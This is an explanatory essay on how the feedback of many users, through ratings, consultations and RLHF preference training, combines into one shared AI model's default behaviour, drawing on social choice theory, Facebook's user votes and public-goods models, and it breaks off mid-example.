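# How the feedback of many users can set the behaviour of one shared AI model

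## One model, many users and one outcome

A shared AI model behaves the same way for all its users, apart from what they put in the conversation. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, serves a very large number of people with the same default answer length, readiness to agree with the user, and range of requests it declines. The companies that train shared models collect people's opinions about these defaults and combine them into a single result, which makes each default a collective decision. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how the preferences of many people combine into one choice, therefore applies to it.

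### How opinions reach the model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the stages of development as data preparation, pre-training, post-training, and evaluation and improvement after deployment. Much of the human judgement enters in post-training, through preference training, which means training a model on human judgements of its outputs, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People called annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses many of these judgements to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores each output by predicting how much people will like it. The developer then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving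 too far from its starting point.

The method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one right answer. Halpern and colleagues argue that when the disagreement is real, fitting the reward model amounts to preference aggregation, because each response gets a single score that has to represent people who wanted different things. An and Du (2026) argue more broadly in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine-learning systems already work as social choice mechanisms, often without anyone having examined their rules in that light.

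For years, ordinary people took part in AI development only through writing of theirs that ended up in the training data, which *Constraining Participation* (2024) counts as a passive and involuntary form of participation. Feedback buttons in public chat interfaces then let users take part voluntarily. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. If a user gives a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to the rating, even if the user has opted out.

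Public consultations can shape the written rules for a model's behaviour. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document of background values and explicit rules for how its models should behave, and revises it partly in response to public comment (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Spec and adopted some changes where the two disagreed. Earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 participants had also led to changes, although OpenAI acknowledges in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that those studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

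Ratings, comparisons, votes and survey answers are all reports, meaning things people tell the system about their preferences. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns all the reports into one outcome. In preference training, the rule is a formula in the training code. In a consultation, it includes the judgement of the staff who read the answers, and nobody outside the company can write that part down.

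### The default as a public good

A model's default behaviour is an indivisible outcome, meaning that it applies to everyone at once and cannot be split into a separate share for each person. A company can divide 100 dollars among ten users by giving each of them ten, but it cannot divide a default this way. If 60% of users want the model to add a warning to medical answers and 40% do not, the company may settle on a shorter warning, but every user then gets the shorter warning.

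A well-chosen default is roughly what economists call a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry defines such a good as both non-rivalrous and non-excludable, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep non-contributors from using it. A default is non-rivalrous because a million people can enjoy a better-judged answer style as easily as one. A company can exclude people from the model by charging a subscription, and economists call a good that is non-rivalrous but excludable a club good. But if the company changes the default for everyone with access, it cannot reserve the improvement for those who sent ratings. Users also cannot choose how much of a public good they receive. The entry's example is national defence, where every resident receives the level the country has produced, whatever level they would have preferred.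 A user can escape part of a model's default by asking for shorter answers, but asking will not always undo a refusal.

The usual problem with public goods is free riding. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. If neither pays, neither gains anything. Bob is better off not paying whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally, so the station isn't built even though both would gain from splitting the cost.

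People are less calculating than this in laboratory public-goods games. Each of ten players might receive €10 and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with €20, but a player who gives nothing while the other nine contribute everything ends up with €28. A purely self-interested player would therefore give nothing. Players typically contribute between 40% and 60% of the total possible, and contributions decline as the game repeats. These experiments only partly resemble user feedback, because every player wants a bigger pot, whereas users may want opposite defaults, and a person who rates answers also pulls the default in a particular direction.

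### Participation, truth and influence

People often confuse three questions about systems that collect reports. The participation question is whether the benefit to a person of sending a report outweighs the time, attention and privacy they give up. The truthfulness question is whether someone who reports could get a better result by reporting something false. The influence question is how much the outcome changes, or how likely it is to change, when one person changes their report. A person is pivotal if their report changes the outcome, given everyone else's reports.

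For truthfulness the standard is strict. A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities* explains the appeal: people under such a rule need not think about what anyone else will do. An and Du give the corresponding measure, which they call regret. Fix everyone else's reports, find the false report that would serve person *i* best, and subtract the value that *i* gets from honesty:

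regret of *i* = (value to *i* of the outcome after the best misreport) − (value to *i* of the outcome after the true report)

A strategyproof rule has zero regret for every person and every combination of reports.

Zero regret is easy to achieve if a rule has no other goal to meet. Suppose a company asks a million users how the model should behave, deletes the answers and ships the default it had already chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry calls such a rule an imposed procedure. No user can gain by lying, because no report affects the result, so the rule is strategyproof but gives users no influence. A dictatorship, in which one person has all the influence, is also strategyproof.

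An incentive to take part and an incentive to be honest can also exist separately. A paid annotator has a good reason to take part whatever happens to the labels, but a flat wage per label gives no reason to label carefully. Under a majority vote between two options, honesty is always safe because voting against one's own preference can only help the wrong side, yet voting may not be worth the effort. Influence does limit the incentives to take part and to misreport, at least for people who care only about the outcome, because a report that changes nothing isn't worth the effort of sending or falsifying.

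### How often one vote decides

Suppose 1,000,001 users decide by majority vote whether a model adds a warning to medical answers by default. One user's vote decides the outcome exactly when the other 1,000,000 votes split evenly. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) similarly defines a voter's power as the probability that "yes" wins if the voter says yes, minus the probability that "yes" wins if the voter says no, with all other votes held constant. This difference depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the other voters.

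The traditional assumption is that each of the million users votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. The number of yes votes then has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so it almost always falls within 1,500 votes of a tie. A tie is the most likely count, and with *n* users its probability is about √(2/(π*n*)), or 1 in 1,250 here. A hundred times as many users would reduce that only to about 1 in 12,500.

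If each of the others instead says yes with probability 0.51, the expected count is 510,000, still with a standard deviation of about 500, so a tie is 20 standard deviations away. The probability of a tie is the coin-toss figure multiplied by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49) raised to the power 500,000. The bracket is 0.9996, but raised to that power it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which makes the probability of a tie about 10⁻⁹⁰. Owen and Grofman, in *To vote or not to vote*, show that this probability falls exponentially with the square of the distance between the probability of a yes and 0.5. At 0.52, the probability of a tie is about 10⁻³⁵¹.

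Another approach is to treat the level of support as unknown. If every level from 0% to 100% is equally likely, every count of yes votes from zero to a million is equally likely too. Only one of these 1,000,001 counts is the tie, so its probability is exactly 1/*n*.

| Assumption about the other 1,000,000 users | Chance of being pivotal | Private stake at which one cent of effort pays |
|---|---|---|
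| Each says yes with probability 0.50 | about 1 in 1,250 | about $12.50 |
| Each says yes with probability 0.51 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ | about $10⁸⁸ |
| Level of support unknown, all levels equally likely | 1 in 1,000,001 | about $10,000 |

The first two rows differ so much because both fix the probability of a yes vote and treat the votes as independent. With a million votes, the yes share is almost certain to land within 0.15 percentage points of its expected value. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, points out that the result then depends on whether the modeller centres this narrow forecast on 50% or just beside it, which is close to assuming the answer. In the third row, uncertainty about the level of support widens the forecast. The chance that one vote is decisive in such cases is approximately the probability density of the level of support at one half, divided by *n*. If support is equally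 likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the density is 5 and the chance is about 1 in 200,000.

Election results support the third approach. If a million voters each tossed a coin, the typical margin would be 0.1 percentage points, but Gelman and colleagues observe that margins in large elections are usually much wider. They count about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives in a century, of which about 500 ended within 1,000 votes and none in a tie. Spread evenly over the roughly 2,000 possible margins in that range, those 500 elections suggest a chance of about 1 in 80,000 for any exact margin, including a tie. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* uses forecasts to estimate a chance of about 1 in 10 million that one vote decides a close US presidential election. The 0.51 kind of model fits real elections no better than the coin-toss model.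 Ord recalls that in 1985 a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had 2,461,708 voters. Under that kind of model, such a result would not be expected within the lifetime of the universe. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, traces the error to assuming that voters know in advance how support is divided, and credits Good and Mayer with the correct formulation in 1975.

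A user base resembles an electorate. Users share languages, press coverage and the same interface, so their opinions move together, and the level of support is uncertain before anyone asks them. With *n* users, a reasonable first estimate of one user's chance of being pivotal is therefore 1/*n*, adjusted for how contested the default is. Ord shows that the chance is at least 2*p*/*n* if the forecast of the vote share has a single peak, where *p* is the probability that the less favoured side wins. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, each of the million users has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding the outcome. The chance can be far smaller on lopsided questions. If earlier surveys put support at 60%, give or take a percentage point, it drops below 10⁻²⁶, and many defaults are probably of this sort.

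Even a 1/*n* chance of deciding the outcome can matter when one counts the benefit to others. Suppose there are a million users and the better default is worth an average of one dollar more to each. A vote with a one-in-a-million chance of securing it has an expected value of a ten-thousandth of a cent to the voter, but about one dollar to all users together. Ord treats 1/*n* as a landmark because voting becomes worthwhile for the good it does the community at about that point. The argument may be weaker for defaults, because a vote is pivotal only when half the other voters want the opposite. Either result then benefits one half at the expense of the other, so an average gain of one dollar may be hard to reach.

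Developers rarely settle a default by a single majority vote, and under many other rules each user is certain to shift the result slightly. If the default answer length is the mean of the lengths that 1,000,001 users ask for, a user who raises their request from 100 words to 1,100 lengthens everyone's answers by about a thousandth of a word. Under majority voting, the same user would have a tiny chance of changing the whole outcome. Under both rules, a user's influence shrinks as the number of users grows, but only the mean gives users a reason to exaggerate.

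### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Majority voting on a yes-or-no question is strategyproof and gives every vote the same weight. With three or more options the combination fails, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each person and return a winner. It assumes the following:

- At least three different outcomes can actually win.
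- Preferences are unrestricted: people may hold, and submit, any ranking whatever.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner, and chance plays no part in picking it.
- No payments change hands, so people care only about which outcome wins.

Under these conditions, every strategyproof rule is dictatorial. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) explains that a dictatorial rule guarantees one particular person their first choice among the possible outcomes.

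The Borda count is a reasonable voting rule, but it can reward a voter for lying. With four options, voters give four points to their first choice, three to their second, two to their third and one to their last. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen people rank four answer styles. Six rank them brief, detailed, formal, chatty. Eight rank them detailed, brief, chatty, formal. The fifteenth, Ana, honestly ranks them chatty, brief, detailed, formal. Detailed wins with 52 points to 51 for brief. Ana prefers brief to detailed, so she submits brief, chatty, formal, detailed instead. Her ballot is pivotal, and brief now wins by 52 to 51.

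The theorem shows only that such a situation exists for every non-dictatorial rule, not how often one arises. Ana also needed to know how fourteen other people had voted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that real voters seldom have such information, or the computing power to use it. This objection is reasonable for a million users, because a lone misreport will hardly ever change the result, but it is weaker for an organised group, whose members can pool their information and votes.

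Relaxing any one of the theorem's conditions is a way to avoid its conclusion. The simplest way is to limit the options to two, but whoever chooses those two then holds much of the power.

More rules are strategyproof, meaning that no user can gain by misreporting their preferences, when those preferences are restricted. Suppose each user has an ideal answer length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it, which is called having single-peaked preferences. Moulin showed in 1980 that rules which choose the median are then strategyproof, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If five users have ideals of 100, 150, 200, 400 and 900 words, the median is 200. The user who wants 400 gains nothing by asking for 2,000, because the median would still be 200, and asking for less than 200 would move it further from 400. Under the mean, which is 350, the same user could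 ask for 650 and get exactly 400.

Payments work by changing what people care about. If everyone values money, and each person's charge depends in the right way on the harm their report does to others, exaggerating becomes expensive. VCG payments, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, are the classic example.

Adding chance to a voting scheme can remove the incentive to lie, but it has drawbacks. Gibbard describes a scheme in which the organiser draws one ballot from a hat and adopts its first choice. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and a false first choice would then give the voter an option they like less. Another of his schemes draws two options at random and lets a majority decide between them. He proved that when voters rank the options without ties, every strategyproof scheme is a random mixture of schemes in which only one person's ballot counts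 and schemes confined to a fixed pair of options. He considered all of them unattractive as ways of making community decisions.

The theorem covers rules whose only input is what people choose to report, but a developer can also observe how people behave. Halpern and colleagues note that the time an annotator takes to compare two responses can indicate how strongly they prefer one, which the choice alone doesn't show. Such evidence falls outside the theorem only while people aren't changing their behaviour to influence the model. An annotator who learns that quick answers count for more can hurry on purpose, which makes response time another report that the theorem covers.

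## Facebook's user votes and online ratings: who takes part when one report hardly counts

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook asked its users to vote on the site's rules three times. The outcome was indivisible because one set of rules applied to every account. By the last vote, the site had more than a billion active users. Fewer than one user in 300 took part in each vote. In *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos write that they know of no other large-scale attempt to let social media users decide on data policy.

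### Three votes on the rules of the site

Facebook's user votes grew out of a dispute over its terms of use. In February 2009 the company gave itself the right to keep using people's information after they left the site, but it backed down when users and privacy groups protested. Facebook (2009) then promised to publish future policy changes for comment and to hold a vote on any that drew 7,000 comments. The result would be binding if more than 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise. The scheme did not cover decisions about products.

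Facebook skipped the comment trigger for the April 2009 vote and asked users to choose between the old terms and a new set of documents. Ortutay (2009), in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, reported that more than 600,000 of 200 million users voted, about a hundredth of the number needed for a binding result. Nearly three-quarters of voters supported the new documents, and Facebook adopted them although the result was only advisory. According to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, the company said it would consider lowering the 30% threshold.

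In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Elliot Schrage, the company's vice-president for communications and public policy, invited users to vote again in June 2012, on revised versions of Facebook's Statement of Rights and Responsibilities and its Data Use Policy. The threshold was still 30%. Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the audited count, in which 297,883 of 342,632 voters wanted to keep the existing documents, but Facebook adopted the new ones.

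In November 2012, Facebook proposed ending the votes altogether (Schrage, 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*). The same package included new message filters and, according to Engelmann and colleagues, joined users' Instagram data to their Facebook profiles. Users could only accept or reject the whole package. Of the 668,872 who voted, 589,141 rejected it (Schrage, 2012, *Our Site Governance Vote*). Facebook adopted the package and held no further votes.

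| Vote | Active users | Votes needed to bind | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | over 600,000 | 0.32% | 74.3% for the new rules |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | over 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 86.9% for the old rules |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 318 million | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88.1% for the old rules |

Voting took a fair amount of work. In 2009 the old and new documents overlapped so much that users had to read them side by side, which the Los Angeles Times article *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) estimated would take an hour. In 2012 a conscientious user had to read the changes, comment on one page and vote through an app on another. Many people also seem not to have known about the vote. Schrage wrote that Facebook had told users by email and in their news feeds, but Engelmann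 and colleagues, who analysed 5,269 comments posted around the last vote, found people complaining that the notice had gone to a spam folder or that they had learned of the vote a day late. They point out that Facebook knew how to do better. In an experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 US congressional elections, messages showing that people's friends had voted were much more effective than plain information.

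Low turnout therefore doesn't prove that users had weighed up the value of a vote and found it too small, though a user who had done the calculation would have had good reason not to vote.

### What the quorum did to one vote

In December 2012, a Facebook user who wanted to keep the old rules could save them with one ballot in only two situations. Either turnout stood exactly at the quorum of 318 million with a majority against the change, so that one more ballot made the result binding, or turnout was already above the quorum and the two sides were level. After turnouts of 0.32% and 0.04% in earlier votes, neither was a serious possibility. Before the June vote closed, with 290,000 ballots in, Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice your vote* called it a farce and said that the quorum would not be reached.

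Suppose a very hopeful user still gives turnout a one-in-a-million chance of landing between 25% and 35%, with every count in that range equally likely. Among a billion users, the range contains 100 million possible counts, so the chance that turnout stops exactly one vote short of the quorum is about 1 in 100 trillion. The same user would have had about a 1 in a billion chance of deciding a simple majority vote with an unknown level of support, so the quorum makes the ballot 100,000 times less likely to matter.

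It also removes most of the public-spirited reason to vote. If keeping the old rules is worth one dollar to the average user, the expected total benefit of one ballot to the billion users falls from about one dollar to a thousandth of a cent.

Supporters of the company faced a different problem, because voting could hurt their own side. Suppose 200 million of a billion users oppose a change and 150 million favour it. If all of them vote, turnout is 35% and Facebook must drop the change. If the supporters don't vote, turnout is 20%, the result is only advisory and Facebook can go ahead. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof only if people cannot do better by not voting, and with this quorum they sometimes could. Some supporters may have stayed away in 2012 for that reason, although people who are content with a change also have less reason to vote.

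Facebook's user votes give little evidence that an advisory vote puts pressure on a company. In 2009 Facebook accepted a turnout of 0.32% as enough to adopt rules it had written, with just under half a million votes in favour. In December 2012 it overrode 589,141 votes against its proposal. Across the three votes, more than 1.6 million people cast ballots, and Facebook enacted its own proposal every time.

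Users with a specific objection may have had more influence by commenting than by voting. Schrage, speaking for Facebook, said that by June 2012 the company had processed more than 150,000 comments and made dozens of substantive changes in response. Engelmann and colleagues, however, judge that comments had little or no influence on Facebook's decisions.

Comments could also force a vote once there were 7,000 of them. That threshold was fixed, but the quorum was a percentage of active users, so it rose as the site grew. Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* reported that the site had 175 million active users when the scheme began, which put the quorum at 52.5 million. By late 2012 the quorum had grown sixfold. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* noted that the comment threshold had become too easy to reach and the quorum harder.

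Activists made use of the comment trigger, which was easy to meet. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, set up a website to gather the comments needed for the June 2012 vote, and supporters pasted the same sentence thousands of times. Facebook gave this as its reason for ending the votes. Schrage wrote that the trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. His objection had some merit, because a rule that only counts comments encourages people to send many of them without saying anything substantive. But Facebook had set the rule itself, and could have changed the trigger or lowered the quorum without abolishing the vote.

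### Ratings as work done for other users

Rating a film takes only seconds, but most of the benefit goes to other people, who get better recommendations. In *Collective Upkeep*, Madsen and Shmaya (2024) treat such feedback as a contribution to a public good and ask how a platform such as Netflix or TikTok could collect enough of it. Their model has so many users that no single contribution affects the outcome, so people must have some reason to contribute other than influencing it.

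They describe the recommendation engine as a machine that is either working or broken. It works while the platform knows which of its films suit which users. It breaks when the library changes, for example when Netflix loses the rights to one set of films and licenses another. To repair it, the platform has to show users the new films and find out what they think of them. Users who contribute have to sit through badly matched films and make the effort to rate them.

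A user who has access to the working engine for a fraction *r* of the time, and contributes for a fraction *p* of the time, gets a payoff of

*r* × *u* − *p* × *c*

where *u* is the benefit of using the working engine and *c* is the cost of contributing. The engine works for a fraction *Q* of the time, its uptime. Nobody can use it for longer than *Q*, and nobody can contribute for longer than 1 − *Q*, because ratings help only while the engine is broken. In the long run, repairs have to keep pace with breakdowns:

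*ρ* × *Q* = average contribution per user

The constant *ρ* measures how often the engine breaks. The platform in the model is benevolent and wants the highest average payoff.

If the platform could simply give orders, it would let everyone use the engine whenever it worked, and would require everyone whose cost was below a certain threshold to contribute whenever it was broken. Everyone else would contribute nothing. The threshold *y* is the value of one repair to the whole group, and it solves

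average *u* − *ρ* × *y* = average of (*y* − *c*), counting only users with *c* below *y*

In an example from the paper, three equally large groups of users have benefits of 5, 1 and 0.1, everyone has a cost of 1, and *ρ* is 1. The average benefit is about 2.03, so the threshold *y* solves 2.03 − *y* = *y* − 1 and is about 1.52. Everyone's cost is below that, so everyone contributes, and the engine works half the time. An occasional user with a cost of 2 would be exempt.

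The plan has the highest average payoff, but users with a benefit of 0.1 end up with −0.45, because they gain 0.05 from the engine and their contributions take away 0.5. They will leave if they can. With a third of the contributors gone, uptime falls from 50% to 40%. Users with a benefit of 1, who were just breaking even, now get 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so they leave too. Only the third who benefit most remain, and the engine works a quarter of the time.

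### Why two tiers are enough

A platform that knew everybody's benefits and costs could prevent these departures by asking each person to contribute no more than they would accept. In the example, when the engine was broken, the keen users would always contribute, the middle group would contribute about half the time, and the least interested about a twentieth of the time. Everybody would have full access, nobody would be worse off than if they left, and the engine would work 34% of the time.

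But the platform has to rely on users to say how much they care about the service. A keen user who claims to be barely interested gets the same access for a twentieth of the work, and their payoff rises from 1.07 to 1.69. If everyone does this, uptime falls from 34% to 5%. Users who lie about their interest may still give honest ratings.

The remedy is to give light contributors less access. In the example, the best scheme that keeps users honest has two membership tiers. Full members can use the engine whenever it works, which is 30% of the time, and contribute for the remaining 70%. Partial members can use it for 20% of the time and contribute for 20%. A keen user gets 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 = 0.8 as a full member and 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.8 as a partial member, so they gain nothing by pretending to be less interested. The middle group joins as partial members and breaks even, while the least interested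 third stays out.

| Plan | Uptime | Payoff at benefit 5 | Payoff at benefit 1 | Payoff at benefit 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes, nobody may leave | 50% | 2.00 | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.52 |
| Same rule, after users leave | 25% | 0.50 | 0 (left) | 0 (left) | 0.17 |
| Contributions fitted to known benefits | 34% | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Two tiers, benefits unknown | 30% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0 (left) | 0.27 |

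Madsen and Shmaya prove that a platform never needs more than two tiers, however varied its users are. Their proof treats the platform as a shop that sells access, with contributions as the price and the ratio of *u* to *c* as each buyer's willingness to pay. A shop with many small buyers would normally do best with one price. Here the price has a ceiling, because nobody can contribute while the engine is working, and a single ceiling can justify at most one additional offer. The practical advice is to require a little feedback from every user and offer a better-tailored service to those who give more.

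Half of the possible gain is still lost, as the first and last rows of the table show. Most of the loss occurs because users are free to leave, which lowers the average payoff from 0.52 to 0.36. The payoff falls further, to 0.27, because the platform doesn't know what users want and so has to exclude people from something they could use without making anyone else worse off.

Withdrawal can go much further when contributions also differ in quality. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, by Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, studies participants who pool data to train one model but could each train their own. If everyone's data quality is known, the best arrangement admits everybody but takes data only from the better contributors. If quality is private and the organiser relies on what participants declare, poor data makes the joint model worse, and the owners of the best data leave to train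 their own. Average quality then drops, and the next best leave. In every stable outcome (in pure strategies), the group is either empty or consists of the single worst contributor. Ordinary chatbot users can't train a comparable model at home, but a hospital or a large company might be able to.

### Large groups without exclusion

The two-tier scheme depends on being able to limit access. Economists' results are much bleaker for goods that nobody can be excluded from. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved the classic result for contributions of money in 1990. They assumed that people's values for the good are private and independent, that nobody can be forced to take part, that contributions must cover the cost, and that the cost per person does not shrink as the group grows. Under these assumptions, the probability of providing the good falls towards zero as the group grows, unless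 even the least interested person values it at more than their share of the cost. This happens even if the good is plainly worth its cost to the group as a whole.

A simple case shows how influence drives the result. Suppose an improvement costs $1 per user, and each user is equally likely to value it at $3 or at nothing. A million users would together value it at about $1.5 million, and it would cost $1 million.

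Users who value it at nothing will pay nothing. A user who values it at $3 can pretend to be one of them. The pretence saves the whole payment but makes the improvement slightly less likely, by an amount *d*, which is the user's influence. The organiser can therefore charge this user at most 3 × *d* on average. Half of the users pay, so the organiser collects at most 1.5 × *d* per user, and this has to cover $1 per user whenever the improvement goes ahead:

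probability that the improvement goes ahead ≤ 1.5 × average *d*

Majority voting gives independent users as much average influence as any rule can. Under it, each user's influence equals the chance that the others tie, about √(2/(π*n*)) for *n* users. The probability that the improvement goes ahead is at most 12% for 100 users, 1.2% for 10,000 and 0.12% for a million. This happens even when everyone acts reasonably, because each person's report affects the outcome so little that there is almost nothing to charge them for.

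If the organiser can exclude people who don't pay, a fee of $2.01 is enough. The half of the users who value the improvement at $3 buy access, the organiser collects about $1,005,000, and the improvement is almost certain to go ahead. These users have no more influence over the outcome than before, but they pay because they would otherwise go without the improvement.

In 2024, Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey extended the pessimistic result to people who have different costs of contributing and limits on how much they can give. Madsen and Shmaya report the conclusion that when no one can be excluded from the good, the best achievable provision falls toward zero as the group grows, unless the cost per person does too. They use the comparison to explain what exclusion adds.

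### Where a shared model fits

A company can limit access to a shared model, so the model looks more like the recommendation engine than the good in the limit results. In principle, the company could also require users to give ratings in return for access.

The exception for falling costs can also apply to feedback on a model's default behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether users prefer longer answers may need 10,000 careful ratings whether the model has a million users or a billion. If each rating takes one cent's worth of effort, the total cost is $100, which is a hundredth of a cent per user with a million users and a thousandth of that with a billion. The limit results apply to goods whose total cost grows with the number of users. Feedback becomes such a good when the developer wants to hear from every group of users separately, or about every kind of request.

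A company can also charge for access and use the money to hire people to rate answers. This deals with free riding on other users' ratings, much as taxes deal with free riding on national defence. But the model then learns from the opinions of the hired raters, who may not want what the subscribers want.

Demanding ratings has a different weakness, because limiting access gives people a reason to respond but doesn't by itself make their responses careful or true. In Madsen and Shmaya's model, every contribution improves the recommendations because the platform learns from it whether a film suits a viewer. A real platform can make a rating prompt difficult to skip, but it can't easily tell a considered answer from a random tap.

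### What a small signal of approval does

People contribute to large public goods without payment or the threat of exclusion, and several experiments have tested whether a little recognition makes them contribute more. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues ran one, reported in *Good Question!* (2026), on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. For 121 days in 2022, a script picked newly posted questions at random and gave some one anonymous upvote, some two and the rest none. To the asker, these looked like ordinary votes from other users. The final sample contained 22,856 people.

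Four weeks later, 28.8% of the people who had received an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others, a relative increase of 6.3%. The difference was larger for answering other people's questions, which is closer to contributing to a public good. 18.4% of those who had received an upvote had done this, compared with 16.3% of the others, a relative increase of 12.9%. A second upvote had no additional effect. By twelve weeks, the effect on asking had faded but the effect on answering remained.

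The experiment lost about a third of its intended sample, mainly because people deleted their questions, and losses were higher in the group without upvotes. That could distort the comparison, but the results held up under worst-case assumptions about who was missing.

Approval was only part of the cause. An upvote on Stack Overflow also moves a question up the rankings, so more people see it and it is more likely to get an answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that most of the effect on asking came directly from the upvote, while a substantial part of the effect on answering came through the help people received. An upvote also adds ten points of reputation, a meaningful gain for a newcomer when the median participant had fifteen.

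Public recognition seems to motivate people more than an anonymous vote does. Wachs and colleagues cite experiments on Wikipedia in which symbolic awards raised the share of editors who stayed by about 20%, and tokens of thanks from other editors raised productivity by 60% over 90 days. Payment can backfire because it tends to reduce the satisfaction people get from helping.

All of these experiments studied people who were already contributing. Two more answerers per hundred is useful to Stack Overflow, but the experiments give no reason to think that upvotes would have raised Facebook's turnout from 0.06% to 30%. They do show that participation can rise while each person's influence stays the same.

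Recognition can also change what people contribute. On Reddit, users who received a paid award from another user posted more, but their posts also became more like the one that had earned the award. On a social news site, one early positive vote raised a post's final rating by 25% because it influenced later voters. A platform that shows people each other's ratings may get more ratings, but later ratings will partly repeat earlier ones.

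## Preference training as a hidden vote

Facebook told its users how it would count their votes, including the 30% quorum. Preference training also turns many people's choices into one result, but its counting rule is a by-product of the formula developers use to estimate how good each response is. Given enough data, this formula ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, the points-based voting rule under which Ana gained by lying about her favourite answer style.

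### From comparisons to a trained model

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*), called its reward, and assumes that a person's choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards:

chance of preferring *y* to *z* = *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

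The function *σ* turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The developer fits the rewards by choosing the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, and training minimises the total penalty. If 70 out of 100 people prefer *y* to *z*, the best fit makes the reward for *y* exceed the reward for *z* by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because *σ*(0.85) is about 70%. With only two responses, the fit is exact. With three or more, one list of rewards usually can't reproduce every share at once, so the fit trades off errors across the pairs.

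The developer then trains the language model on these rewards. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of this step:

new probability of *y* is proportional to (starting probability of *y*) × exp(*s* × *r*(*y*))

Here *s* is the strength of the training. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.7. When *s* is 1, the response with the higher reward becomes twice as likely as the other. When *s* is 5, it becomes 33 times as likely, so strong training can make the model almost always choose it over the other, even though its reward is only modestly higher.

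### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. In Ana's election, an option earned one more point for each option a voter ranked below it, so ranking the options by total points gives the same order as ranking them by this chance.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that preference training orders responses by Borda score under idealised conditions. The developer must know what share of people prefers *y* to *z* for every pair, every pair must count equally, and each response must have its own reward that can take any value. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short:

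1. Take one pair. Let *P* be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*, and let *d* be *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*), so that the model predicts a share of *σ*(*d*). The pair's average penalty is −*P* log *σ*(*d*) − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *σ*(*d*)).
2. If *r*(*y*) rises slightly, this penalty changes at the rate *σ*(*d*) − *P*, which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
3. At the best fit, no small change in *r*(*y*) can reduce the total penalty. The differences between predicted and actual shares must therefore cancel out over all of *y*'s rivals, which means that *y*'s average predicted share equals its average actual share.
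4. The average actual share is *y*'s Borda score.
5. Now count each response as tying with itself. This adds one half to both sides and gives every response the same list of opponents. The average predicted share is then the average of *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) over that list, and it always increases with *r*(*y*). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

If one response wins every comparison, its best-fitting reward is infinite. Developers avoid this by adding a small penalty on large rewards, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

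### A majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 51 of 100 users rank response A over B over C, and the other 49 rank B over C over A. Response A would win a majority vote against either B or C by 51 to 49.

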